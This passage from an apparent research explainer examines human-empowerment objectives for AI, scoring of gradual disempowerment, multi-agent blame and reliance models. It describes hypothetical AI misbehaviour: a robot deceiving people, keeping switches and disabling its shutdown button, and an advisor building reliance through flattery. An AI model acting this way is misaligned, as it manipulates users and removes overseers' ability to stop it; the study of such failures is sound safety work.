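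For a rational person making a one-step choice, with ζ = 1, this power is at least as large as empowerment. The two differ more when people make mistakes. A robot that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but too many options make it harder to pick the right one. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a robot that maximises power offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. This gives about 19 options when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

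The next formula combines everyone's power at one moment:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. The table applies this to Anna and Ben, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no discounting. The robot can go everywhere in all four cases.

| Situation | Anna's power | Ben's power | Combined power P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can reach four rooms | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
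| Anna's door opens for her only half the time | 0.81 bits | 2 bits | 0.28 |
| Anna is locked in | 0 bits | 2 bits | −0.32 |
| Anna is locked in and Ben gains 12 more rooms | 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 |

Anna and Ben have a total of 4 bits in both the first and last rows, but the combined power is much lower in the last row. Even unlimited power for Ben would only raise P to 0, so no gain for him can make up for Anna's confinement.

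This protection weakens as the population grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if at most 2^ξ − 1 others gain, each starting with one bit. At ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 paper, this guarantee covers gains for one other person, and large enough gains for two others would outweigh the loss. To protect one person against gains for eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

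The formula also assumes a fixed list of people. If the list could change, each additional person with limited power would lower P, so a smaller population would score higher. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely in very large settings.

Finally, the long-term score adds up the shortfalls in power over time:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(D_0 + \gamma_r D_1 + \gamma_r^2 D_2 + \dots\right)^{\rho}\right], \qquad D_k = 2^{-\eta P_k}$$

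Here P_k is the combined power k steps from now, so the shortfall D_k is large when people have little power. A larger η favours power that stays steady over time, and a larger ρ makes the robot more averse to uncertainty. The robot usually, but not always, chooses actions that lead to a high L. With the strength of 5 that the researchers used in 2025, each additional bit makes an action 32 times as likely.

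### Do delays matter?

The score L includes a discount factor, γ_r, but Heitzig and Potham argue that delays do not affect the robot's choices. The score is logarithmic, so a delay subtracts the same amount from every action's score and leaves the differences between actions unchanged. They conclude that the measure discourages disempowerment "also in the far future".

The argument works if everything people could achieve takes longer by the same amount. At γ_h = 0.99, an extra 100 steps multiplies each capability by 0.37. With ζ = 2, this lowers Anna's power by 2.9 bits whether she has four options or one, so the difference between the two cases is still 2 bits. (AUP's division by SCALE has a similar effect, since the penalty and the scale shrink together.)

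The argument doesn't work when the harm begins later and people carry on with their lives until then. Suppose one person has 2 bits of power. A safe action keeps the person at 2 bits permanently, while a harmful one leaves the person with 0 bits after some delay. With γ_r = 0.99, ξ = η = ρ = 1, and goals that take no time to attain, the results are as follows.

| Delay before the loss | Difference in L | How much likelier the safe action is |
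|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 1,024 times |
| 100 steps | 1.07 bits | 41 times |
| 365 steps | 0.11 bits | 1.4 times |
| 3,650 steps | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits | equally likely |

The years before the loss add the same large amount to both sums, so the difference that comes afterwards is small by comparison. A robot that always picked the action with the highest score would still choose the safe one, but even a slight estimation error or short-term benefit could change its choice.

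Raising γ_r to 0.99981 increases the last difference to 1.32 bits, which makes the safe action 98 times as likely. The designer therefore has the same choice as with AUP, between a low discount factor that gives little weight to distant harm and a high one that lets more error accumulate. Heitzig and Potham describe γ_r as setting the trade-off between near-term and long-term power.

### Learning the measure

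In a small world without loops, a program can calculate all these quantities exactly by working backwards from the end. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose an algorithm with two phases:

1. **Learn how people behave.** For each person and each possible goal, the robot learns Q-values that predict what the person would do. The model assumes that people sometimes act out of habit and sometimes make mistakes. It also assumes they expect the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make commitments.
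2. **Learn people's power and the robot's policy.** The robot keeps the model of people fixed. It then learns, all at once, how likely each goal is to succeed, how much power each person has, and which of its own actions lead to more power.

Both the estimates of people's success and the robot's own long-term values come from bootstrapping, and the estimates are part of the reward used to learn the robot's values. An error in the estimate of what Anna can achieve therefore becomes an error in the robot's reward, which spreads through the robot's values.

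Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably with a large enough network, but are less certain about the second. In ordinary Q-learning with a table, each full round of updates is guaranteed to shrink the largest error. That guarantee fails here because the robot's policy changes what people can achieve, which changes the robot's reward and then its policy again. To limit this effect, Heitzig and Potham have the robot shift gradually between actions as its estimates change, instead of always choosing the one that looks best.

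Convergence might not determine a single answer either. An example with one person, two states and one goal had up to three self-consistent predictions of the person's behaviour. If the model predicts that the person will often make mistakes later, it estimates a lower value for the better action now, and so predicts that the person is less likely to choose it.

A neural network would also make small errors on impossible goals, and these add up. Suppose Anna can reach four goals with certainty and 10,000 others not at all, but a network gives each impossible goal a value of 0.1. With ζ = 2, the impossible goals contribute 100 to the sum, so her power appears to be 6.70 bits instead of 2. If the robot locks her in so that she can reach only one goal, her power appears to fall to 6.66 bits, a loss of 0.04 bits instead of the true 2.

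Heitzig and Potham tested the algorithm in a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated person. The person could not open the locked door between them and their goal. The robot was not given the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

This is a good demonstration that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a robot that doesn't know the person's goal. But the robot stored its values in a table, so the test doesn't show whether a network could learn them. It also involved only one person, so it doesn't test how the measure combines people's power. The experiment measured the robot's behaviour, not the accuracy of its estimates. The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical tests, but none had turned up by December 2026.

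### Learned empowerment at larger scale

Ellis and colleagues applied empowerment at a larger scale, training language models to help programmers by completing only the predictable parts of their code. When a programmer types boilerplate, each keystroke reveals little about where the program is going, so the programmer has little influence. The assistant should write this text and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

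The method, Empower, uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of text is in programs from existing data. It then trains the assistant on the longest stretch whose total improbability stays below a threshold. This improbability is a rough estimate of an upper bound on empowerment. It measures how unpredictable the programmer is, and someone typing at random would be very unpredictable but have little influence. The estimate also covers only the effect of the person's next action, so it provides little information about long-term influence.

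In simulations where a language model played the programmer, assistants trained with Empower raised its success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a baseline. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, who compared one such assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other model, and deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. These results show that the assistant was useful, but not that its estimates of empowerment were right.

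Other recent studies measure the agent's own empowerment. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates it entirely from recorded data. The network learns 50 skills, each a different way of behaving, and uses bootstrapping to predict which states each skill would lead to. A state has high empowerment if the skills lead from it to clearly different futures.

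The true value is too hard to compute in these simulated robot worlds, so the researchers checked whether maps of the estimates looked sensible. In a maze, the estimates were highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. They also dropped sharply at the entrances to random teleporters, where the robot has no control over what happens next. Four older methods, adapted to recorded data, did not produce comparable maps, and one gave almost every state the highest possible score.

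Maps like these are weak evidence because it is easy to find an explanation for them afterwards. For example, when a robot arm lifted a block, its estimated empowerment fell. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper has to stay closed to hold the block, but a rise would have been just as easy to explain. In a more objective test, they rewarded agents for visiting states with high estimates, and the agents learned faster or performed better on several tasks and did no worse on the others. The estimates also have a ceiling, since with 50 skills they cannot exceed 5.6 bits.

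*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used learned skills in a similar way in Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft. Without any reward from the game, the agents gathered materials, made tools and built shelters. They unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of this kind.

Ji and colleagues warn that a high estimate can be meaningless, because an agent can score well through trivial variations in its movements. They therefore scored behaviour separately, for example by how close a simulated ant stayed to a ball. They also had to choose what the agent should have influence over. The ant went to the middle of the arena when they counted all 42 variables describing the ant and the ball, but it went to the ball when they counted only the ball's position. Designers of a measure of human influence would similarly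 have to decide in advance which parts of society matter.

An estimate can sometimes be checked directly. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) compares the output of its estimator, EELMA, with directly computed values. The paper suggests using EELMA to screen language-model agents for power-seeking. Such screening would address a risk Ellis and colleagues mention, that someone could train an assistant to empower itself instead of its user.

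### Side effects of empowering people

A robot that maximises people's power may do so by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one cooperates, that person has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person therefore does better by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose.

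Suppose the robot can choose what each of the two people believes about the other. With accurate beliefs, one cooperates and the other takes advantage, which gives a combined power of −3.32 bits at ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. If the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and their combined power rises to −1.83 bits. The robot therefore prefers to mislead them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the difference between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts. They also say it isn't clear that such manipulation is undesirable when it increases people's power overall.

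The robot may also gain power without aiming to. In another of their examples, it opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would only delay opening the next box. With ten switches per box and four readable labels, a person has 20 switches after five boxes and the robot has 30. If the next box opens only after someone has flipped the unreadable switches, the robot flips them.

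The human power score doesn't count the robot's 30 switches, whereas AUP would penalize the robot for gaining them. A designer might therefore want to measure both the agent's options and people's.

The robot also has a reason to protect itself, since people lose its help if it is gone. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, it usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it. If its help is valuable enough, or if people are likely to pause it often, it may disable the pause button too. To discourage this dependence on its help, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people.

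All these scores rely on the robot's model of the world and of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models that lead to wishful thinking. If the model overestimates how well Anna copes with a new system, for example, the robot will record a gain in her power when she has lost some. They call for independent researchers to look for such failures before anyone relies on the approach.

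## Can a slow loss of human influence show up in a step-by-step score?

A step-by-step score can show a slow loss of human influence if one agent causes the whole loss and the values used to compute the score are exact, because the many small penalties then add up to the right total. Gradual disempowerment, a much-discussed scenario of this kind, doesn't meet these conditions. Many AI systems would cause the loss together, much of it would happen whatever any one of them did, and each step could be far smaller than the error in a learned value.

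### Why no single step looks harmful

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They say the economy, culture and government serve people partly because people act deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting and striking. A less visible but probably more important reason is that these systems have always needed people to function. If AI systems take over people's roles, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to serve people.

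In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge of decisions to lose out to firms that delegate those decisions to AI. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and the economy responds less to what they want. The decline can begin before AI is able to do a job, because a firm that expects to automate the job soon has little reason to train anyone for it.

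Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, which has limited the spread of harmful ideas. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves would weaken this limit. Governments have depended on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to today's oil states, which rely less on their citizens and answer to them less.

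Problems in one area can also spread to the others. For example, a government that supports people who have lost their jobs protects them from poverty but makes them dependent on the state when the state needs them less.

Each step in a slow loss of human influence may be a sensible choice, such as a firm buying a cheaper service, a ministry speeding up its casework, or a lonely person talking to an AI companion. Every AI system involved might do what its users asked. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the danger to "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts".

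### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes the loss worse and leaves out social resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. Jedlička also expects several diverging paths instead of one worldwide decline, because institutions differ between countries. The European Union's social protections may soften job losses, and China's government can control deployment more tightly. Fear of advanced AI might even cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

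The objection weakens the case for a smooth, global decline more than the case for disempowerment itself. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that the decline could continue for years before unrest interrupts it. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and governments to use AI to stop unrest early. Both papers rely on mechanisms and historical examples, and neither includes an estimate of how likely resistance is to succeed.

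An optimal value of what people could achieve assumes that they will organise, strike and vote as effectively as possible, so it stays high as long as they could still recover their influence. The loss would then appear all at once, when the last chance to reverse it passes, and the action taken at that moment would receive the penalty. A value based on how people actually behave would fall earlier, but calculating it requires predicting whether people will resist, which is disputed.

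### Adding up small losses

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one agent runs part of an economy, and that a score measures how well people could still achieve a wide range of goals. This human option value starts at 100. Each of the agent's actions lowers it by 0.1%, while doing nothing leaves it unchanged. The first action costs people 0.1 units, the next slightly less, and after about 693 actions the value has halved:

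$$100 \times 0.999^{693} \approx 50$$

With exact values, a stepwise penalty captures the whole loss. Each penalty is the value before an action minus the value after it, so the values in between cancel:

$$(V_0 - V_1) + (V_1 - V_2) + \dots + (V_{692} - V_{693}) = V_0 - V_{693} \approx 50$$

The agent therefore can't reduce its total penalty by dividing the damage into small steps.

The agent may still gain more reward from doing the damage than it loses in penalties. If the designer divides each penalty by the value of doing nothing, as AUP does, and uses λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.00067 per action. It loses 0.46 in total for halving the human option value, which is less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the AUP gridworlds. Halving the value again, from 50 to 25, adds another penalty of 0.46. The penalty therefore gives an agent that earns more than 0.00067 per action no reason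 to stop.

### Effects smaller than the error

Now suppose that each Q-value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. This is only 1% of the starting value, but ten times the effect of an action. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. As with noisy rollouts, AUP penalizes even an action with no effect, here by an average of

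$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.128$$

An action that lowers the human option value by 0.1 receives an average penalty of 1.131. The reduction barely affects the penalty because it makes differences in one direction slightly larger and differences in the other slightly smaller. The penalty uses absolute values, so these changes nearly cancel.

An agent that halves people's options over 693 actions would receive a total penalty of about 783, while an agent that takes 693 harmless actions would receive about 782. The penalty gives both agents a strong reason to do nothing, but almost no reason to prefer harmless actions to harmful ones.

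A penalty on losses alone works better. It averages 0.564 for the harmless action and 0.616 for the harmful one, so about half of the true effect remains. A signed difference would preserve the full effect on average, but it would also reward the agent for every apparent gain.

The designer could also average many estimates of each Q-value before comparing them. About 800 independent estimates per Q-value would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.05, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.1. Once the human option value has fallen to 50, each action removes only 0.05 units, so the designer would need about 3,200 estimates per Q-value.

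Averaging the estimates doesn't remove an error they all share, and such an error is plausible here. Past automation usually left people other work to move into, and networks trained on that history might all predict that AI will do the same.

### Losses that would happen anyway

A step-by-step score that compares acting with doing nothing leaves out any loss that would happen either way, even if the value estimates are exact. If human option value falls by 0.1% per step whether or not the agent acts, both values in the comparison fall equally and the penalty at each step is zero. After 693 steps, people have lost half their option value, and the agent's total penalty is still zero.

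The measure is supposed to work this way for a single agent. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) explain that bad default outcomes "don't count as side effects" because the agent doesn't cause them.

But as with the open front door, the default soon includes the results of the agent's own earlier actions. Suppose a company hands its accounts to an AI system and stops training accountants. A few years later, nobody on the staff can do the work. If the system did nothing for a day, the accounts would go undone, so another day of its work looks helpful. The more people depend on an AI system, the worse the results of its inaction become, and the better its actions look by comparison.

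### Five firms and one job

Competition can hide a loss in the same way. In another invented example, five firms sell the same service, and all of them plan to automate it. People's jobs in that service are worth 10 units of human option value. If any one firm automates, the others have to match its prices, and the jobs disappear.

Each firm's AI system compares automating with doing nothing. If it does nothing, the other four firms automate and the jobs disappear anyway. The difference is zero for every firm, so none receives a penalty for the loss of 10 units.

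The result depends on what the estimator predicts about the other firms. If it learned from a period in which none of them automated, it predicts that the jobs will survive as long as its own firm doesn't automate, so the first firm to automate receives the full penalty of 10. Once the estimator has learned that the competitors will automate anyway, the penalty disappears, so more accurate predictions make the score worse at registering the loss.

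A threshold can put the whole penalty on one firm. Suppose a college trains people for this work and closes when fewer than three of the five firms hire its graduates. If the firms stop hiring one at a time, and each expects the rest to continue, the third firm to stop receives the whole penalty and the other four receive none. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in general as non-linear and caused by many agents.

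Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) address a similar problem in moral responsibility in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. A definition of blame for single agents fails when a group could have avoided an outcome by coordinating, so they define blameworthiness for the group as a whole.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare several ways to divide blame within a group. The simplest measures how much better the outcome would be if one agent alone improved its behaviour. When agents need to coordinate, this method can assign very little blame, and in the example of the five firms it assigns none.

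The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does divide the whole loss among the agents. It is calculated by switching the agents to better behaviour one at a time, recording how much each switch adds, and averaging over every possible order. In the example, the jobs survive only when the last of the five firms decides not to automate. Each firm comes last in a fifth of the orders, so each receives a penalty of 2.

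Calculating Shapley blame takes a lot of computation when there are many agents, because it considers every group they can form. Five firms can form 32 groups, while 100 firms can form about 10³⁰. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that an agent's Shapley blame can rise when it behaves better. In their simulations, methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to uncertainty about the agents' policies.

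### Influence missing from the data

An estimator can't respond to something its input leaves out. Two towns could have the same wages, prices and output, even though a strike would stop production in the first, while AI systems would carry on without the workers in the second. If the input contains only those three measures, the estimator gives both towns the same value. An agent that turned the first town into the second would receive no penalty, however much data the estimator had learned from.

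Economic growth can make a slow loss of human influence harder to detect in a step-by-step score. Kulveit and colleagues describe a form of disempowerment in which people become richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. A score based on the goods and activities available to people would then rise.

A score that adds up all of people's options has a related weakness. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, empowerment can stay the same because one option has taken the place of another. Similarly, people could lose the ability to change the law but gain new kinds of entertainment, leaving the total unchanged.

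Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They list coarse measurements and lagging indicators among the ways people can lose it. Lagging indicators are especially bad for a stepwise score. If a statistic reflects people's influence 250 steps ago, it is the same right after an action as after a no-op, so the penalty is zero. Watching the statistic over a long period would reveal the decline, but only after a delay. In the example of a 0.1% loss per step, the true value is about 39 by the time the statistic reaches 50. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up authority.

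Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI system gains it. If so, AUP's penalty on an agent's own gains may not make up for missing data about people.

### Comparing with the original state

The designer could compare the present state with the agent's starting state. After 693 steps, the human option value has fallen by 50 units, while the error in a single comparison is still only about 1.4. The loss is already twice the error after 29 steps. Adding up 693 signed stepwise differences with independent errors would also give a loss of 50, but with a standard error of 37.

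This comparison also includes losses that would have happened anyway. In the example of the five firms, the jobs existed at the start, so each firm now receives a penalty of 10. But a sixth firm that kept its staff receives the same penalty, and its AI system can reduce that penalty only by interfering with the other five firms. Over several years, the comparison would include the effects of elections, inventions and changing tastes, so the agent would have a reason to resist any of these that lowered its score.

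The inaction baseline gives the agent less reason to interfere, but it still requires a long simulation. The other firms would have automated even if the agent had never acted, so the loss again does not show up in the score.

Either comparison can reveal a large loss without showing which action to change. The agent's next action still lowers the value by less than 0.1 units, so choosing between two actions is as hard as before.

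### A shared budget

A fixed limit would stop an agent even when its rewards outweigh the penalties. Designers could set a shared limit for all agents of, say, 5 units of lost human option value, and forbid any further loss once the agents reach it. In the example with one agent, the agent would reach the limit after 51 actions.

With many agents, someone has to divide the budget. If 1,000 agents receive equal shares, each is allowed to cause a loss of only 0.005 units. Detecting a loss that small, with the same errors as before, would take about 320,000 independent estimates of each value. If the agents draw on the budget freely instead, each has a reason to use it before the others do.

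The budget also constrains only those who take part. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as a stopgap. They warn that such limits mean giving up some of AI's benefits, which encourages people to get around the limits, and that countries that accept them may fall behind countries that don't.

### Scoring a whole fleet

Designers could also score many agents together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) does this with robots that are harmless alone but cause problems as a group. For example, one warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor, but several at once block the way for people.

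Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates a penalty for the combined plans and divides it among the robots, which plan again. A robot's share depends on how much lower the joint penalty could have been if that robot had acted differently, such as by carrying a smaller box. Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulation and on mobile robots, and report that it reduced side effects even though only some of the robots changed their plans.

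The monitor needs a model of the side effect, which its designers must build in or learn from human feedback. Nobody has such a model for human influence over society. The robots also prioritize their tasks over avoiding side effects, which would be hard to defend if the side effect were permanent human disempowerment.

The table applies four rules to the five firms and a sixth that kept its staff. The jobs are again worth 10 units.

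| Rule | Penalty for each of the five firms | Penalty for the sixth firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action compared with a no-op | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present compared with the original state | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula | 1.67 | 1.67 | 10 |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula gives every agent the same base blame and adds more for harm the agent could have prevented alone. No firm could have saved the jobs alone, so all six receive equal penalties, including the one that did nothing wrong.

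Companies that run AI assistants can already measure some effects across all the copies of a system in use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

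The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Someone who read 1,000 conversations would expect to find less than one case, while 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000. In the full sample, the rate corresponds to roughly 1,140 conversations, enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 3% of its value. A larger sample wouldn't correct the error from the first screening step, which missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs.

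Sharma and colleagues warn that repeated cases can compound, gradually leaving people with lives that don't reflect their values. For privacy reasons, they could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't measure this effect. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A fleet-level measure like this can reveal a trend, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it came from a change in the assistant, its users, or the kind of people who left ratings.

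A developer can still use such rates to choose between policies. Changing how an assistant answers personal questions affects every copy at once, so the developer can compare the number of cases under the old and new policies without having to detect the effect of a single reply. The comparison has to continue after release because, as *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) warns, users may question the assistant less over time.

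Influence over the economy or government is much harder to score this way, because the developer would have to predict how society would change over many years with and without the whole fleet. That again requires a long rollout.

The problem of the five firms also arises when developers compete. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average, so a developer with a more cautious policy might lose users to a rival. If those users would get the same answers from the rival, even a score for the whole fleet would show almost no effect compared with doing nothing.

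## What could an estimator of slow power loss learn from?

A value function learns from outcomes, but gradual disempowerment, in which a society loses its influence to AI, has no completed cases. A single case could take decades to unfold.

An estimator would have to learn from substitutes. Formal models of how people come to depend on AI can produce any number of simulated histories, but nobody has fitted these models to real behaviour. Records of AI use show real behaviour, but only until the conversation ends. Some job-training programmes have results measured years later, but they come from an economy without modern AI. An estimator could learn useful patterns from all of these sources, but none of them could show that the estimator is right about a whole society.

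### An advisor that can only talk

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman models a person who gets advice from an AI system that can't act on its own. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance, ε, is the slow variable, and every message can change it:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

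Here η(m) is how strongly message m builds reliance, for example through flattery, and δ is how quickly reliance fades.

The disempowerment index is what the person could have secured alone minus what the interaction delivers:

$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_t^{\text{beh}}\right]$$

The first value is the most the person could have achieved from the starting state x₀ without the AI, judged by their goals at that time. The second is the most they can expect to achieve from round t onwards, given the advice they actually get and with their reliance held at its current level.

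Oberman splits the index into two losses and a credit. The displacement loss is how much worse the person's situation has become, even if they stopped listening to the advice today. The channel loss is how much less they could guarantee from that situation because some of their behaviour follows advice that might become harmful to them. The credit is how much better the actual advice is than the worst possible advice.

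Suppose the person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. With a reliance of 0.19, they can guarantee only 0.81 per round. If the advisor always recommends the hard task, the person still gets 1, so the credit cancels the channel loss and the index is zero. An estimator trained on the index alone would predict no power loss, although the person depends on the advisor's goodwill. People could be in the same position if AI systems served them well but they could no longer overrule those systems. To detect this dependence, a designer would have to train on the channel loss separately.

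The advisor's reward is the person's approval. A message that builds reliance costs c in approval now, and each unit of reliance adds α in every later round. Oberman's main result is that building reliance pays only if the advisor's discount factor is above

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c\,(1-\delta)}$$

With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, the threshold for γ is 0.909. An advisor with γ = 0.95 is patient enough, but the relationship must also last long enough for later gains to exceed the initial loss of 0.1. If reliance resets to zero after each session, a first reliance-building message gains 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The best advisor therefore sends no such messages in 15 rounds and one in 16. In an open-ended relationship, the formulas give 64 such messages in a row, which raise reliance to 0.47.

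The advisor's reward per round is the same in all three cases. Sessions of 15 rounds contain no loss, so an estimator trained on them, however many there were, could badly underestimate the loss in a relationship that lasts for years. Oberman shows that safety checks have the same problem. Checking a limit on influence only at deployment doesn't bound the later loss, because the conversation itself raises the influence.

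Even a permanent limit on reliance does not bound displacement. Suppose reliance never exceeds 5%, but the advisor always pushes the person towards an irreversible situation. The person then has a 90% chance of reaching it within 45 rounds.

An estimator would learn little from single messages. A message can make a person more reliant on the agent even if it recommends exactly what they would have done anyway, and so has no immediate effect on their behaviour. The estimator's input has to include some measure of reliance, and learning how reliance changes requires following the same people over time.

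The model covers one person and one AI system. It leaves out changes in what the person wants, and the person's unassisted skill never declines. Oberman checked the numerical examples with code but didn't fit the model to data. The advisor in simulated histories would also pursue approval perfectly, which real assistants may not do.

### Two nearly identical people

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the loss of skill that Oberman leaves out. A person has a skill θ between 0 and 1 and delegates a share p of their tasks to an AI system with skill θₐ. Both quantities change over time. Practice raises skill, and delegation lets it decay at a speed set by Δ:

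$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (1-p)\,\theta\,(1-\theta)^2 - \Delta\,p\,\theta^2(1-\theta)$$

Someone with skill x has an average loss of L(x) = (1 − x)² on a task. People delegate more when the AI's loss is lower than their own, and κ sets how quickly they adjust:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,p\,(1-p)\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_a)\right]$$

Almost every starting point leads to one of two outcomes. Either the person reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or they lose all their skill and delegate everything. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, and it passes through the point where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates

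$$p^\dagger = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\,\theta_a}$$

With Huang and Vishnoi's default values, θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this share is one third. If two people start with a skill of 0.5, one who initially delegates 33% of tasks eventually reaches full skill, while one who initially delegates 34% ends up with none. The difference comes from the feedback between skill and reliance, because if their shares had stayed fixed, their skills would have settled at 0.50 and 0.49.

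A value function for long-run skill would have to give the first person a value near 1 and the second a value near 0. This is hard to learn because the two paths separate slowly near the boundary. At the default κ of 3, the gap takes about two units of time to double, so a value function with a short horizon would give both people almost the same value. A smooth network would also blur the boundary and give both people intermediate values.

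The share is also hard to measure. If a researcher observes 50 tasks per person, the estimated share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, seven times the difference between the two people. Reducing the error to one point would take about 2,200 tasks per person. An estimator that averaged over the 7-point uncertainty would penalize an action that moved someone from 33% to 34% by only about 0.06, when the true loss is 1. That penalty may be a fair average over many people, but a society with such a boundary has only one chance to avoid crossing it.

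The boundary also moves when AI improves. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of their tasks will reach full skill if the AI's skill is also 0.5. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the boundary for that person is at most 11%, so they lose all their skill. A new model release could therefore reverse the correct value even though the person's skill and habits stay the same. As with the caretaker who stopped freeing boxes, a frozen network would keep returning the old value unless its input included the AI's skill. For a long forecast, it would also need an estimate of how good AI will become.

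Early results can look encouraging even when delegating to an AI increases loss in the long run. A person with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 34% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 starts with an average loss of 0.32, compared with 0.36 when working alone. In the long run, the loss is 0.25 with the AI and zero without it. Huang and Vishnoi find that a more capable AI can make the apparent benefit last much longer.

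This comparison is probably too harsh on AI, because Huang and Vishnoi assume that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect. They say they want to describe the general pattern rather than offer a calibrated model of human behaviour. The two outcomes persist in most variations of the model, though much of that evidence comes from simulation. If people also learn from the AI's work, for example, those who delegate everything keep some skill.

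Huang and Vishnoi explain how to fit the model to real data, but their worked example uses four periods of invented data. A real study would need to give people randomly chosen tasks without AI, because delegated work shows the AI's skill, not the person's. Similarly, the company that handed its accounts to an AI system could ask its staff to do one month's accounts by hand each year. Few organisations are likely to do this voluntarily, since the work would be slower and probably worse.

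### What the Claude conversations can teach

Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations contains the real behaviour that both models lack, but it measures something different from lost skill or influence. Under its definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if it affects one of these. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by this definition, although a delegation model would record a loss.

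Most of the study's ratings concern the potential for such harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret over sending a message Claude had written.

| Sign of actual harm | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| User adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| User acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
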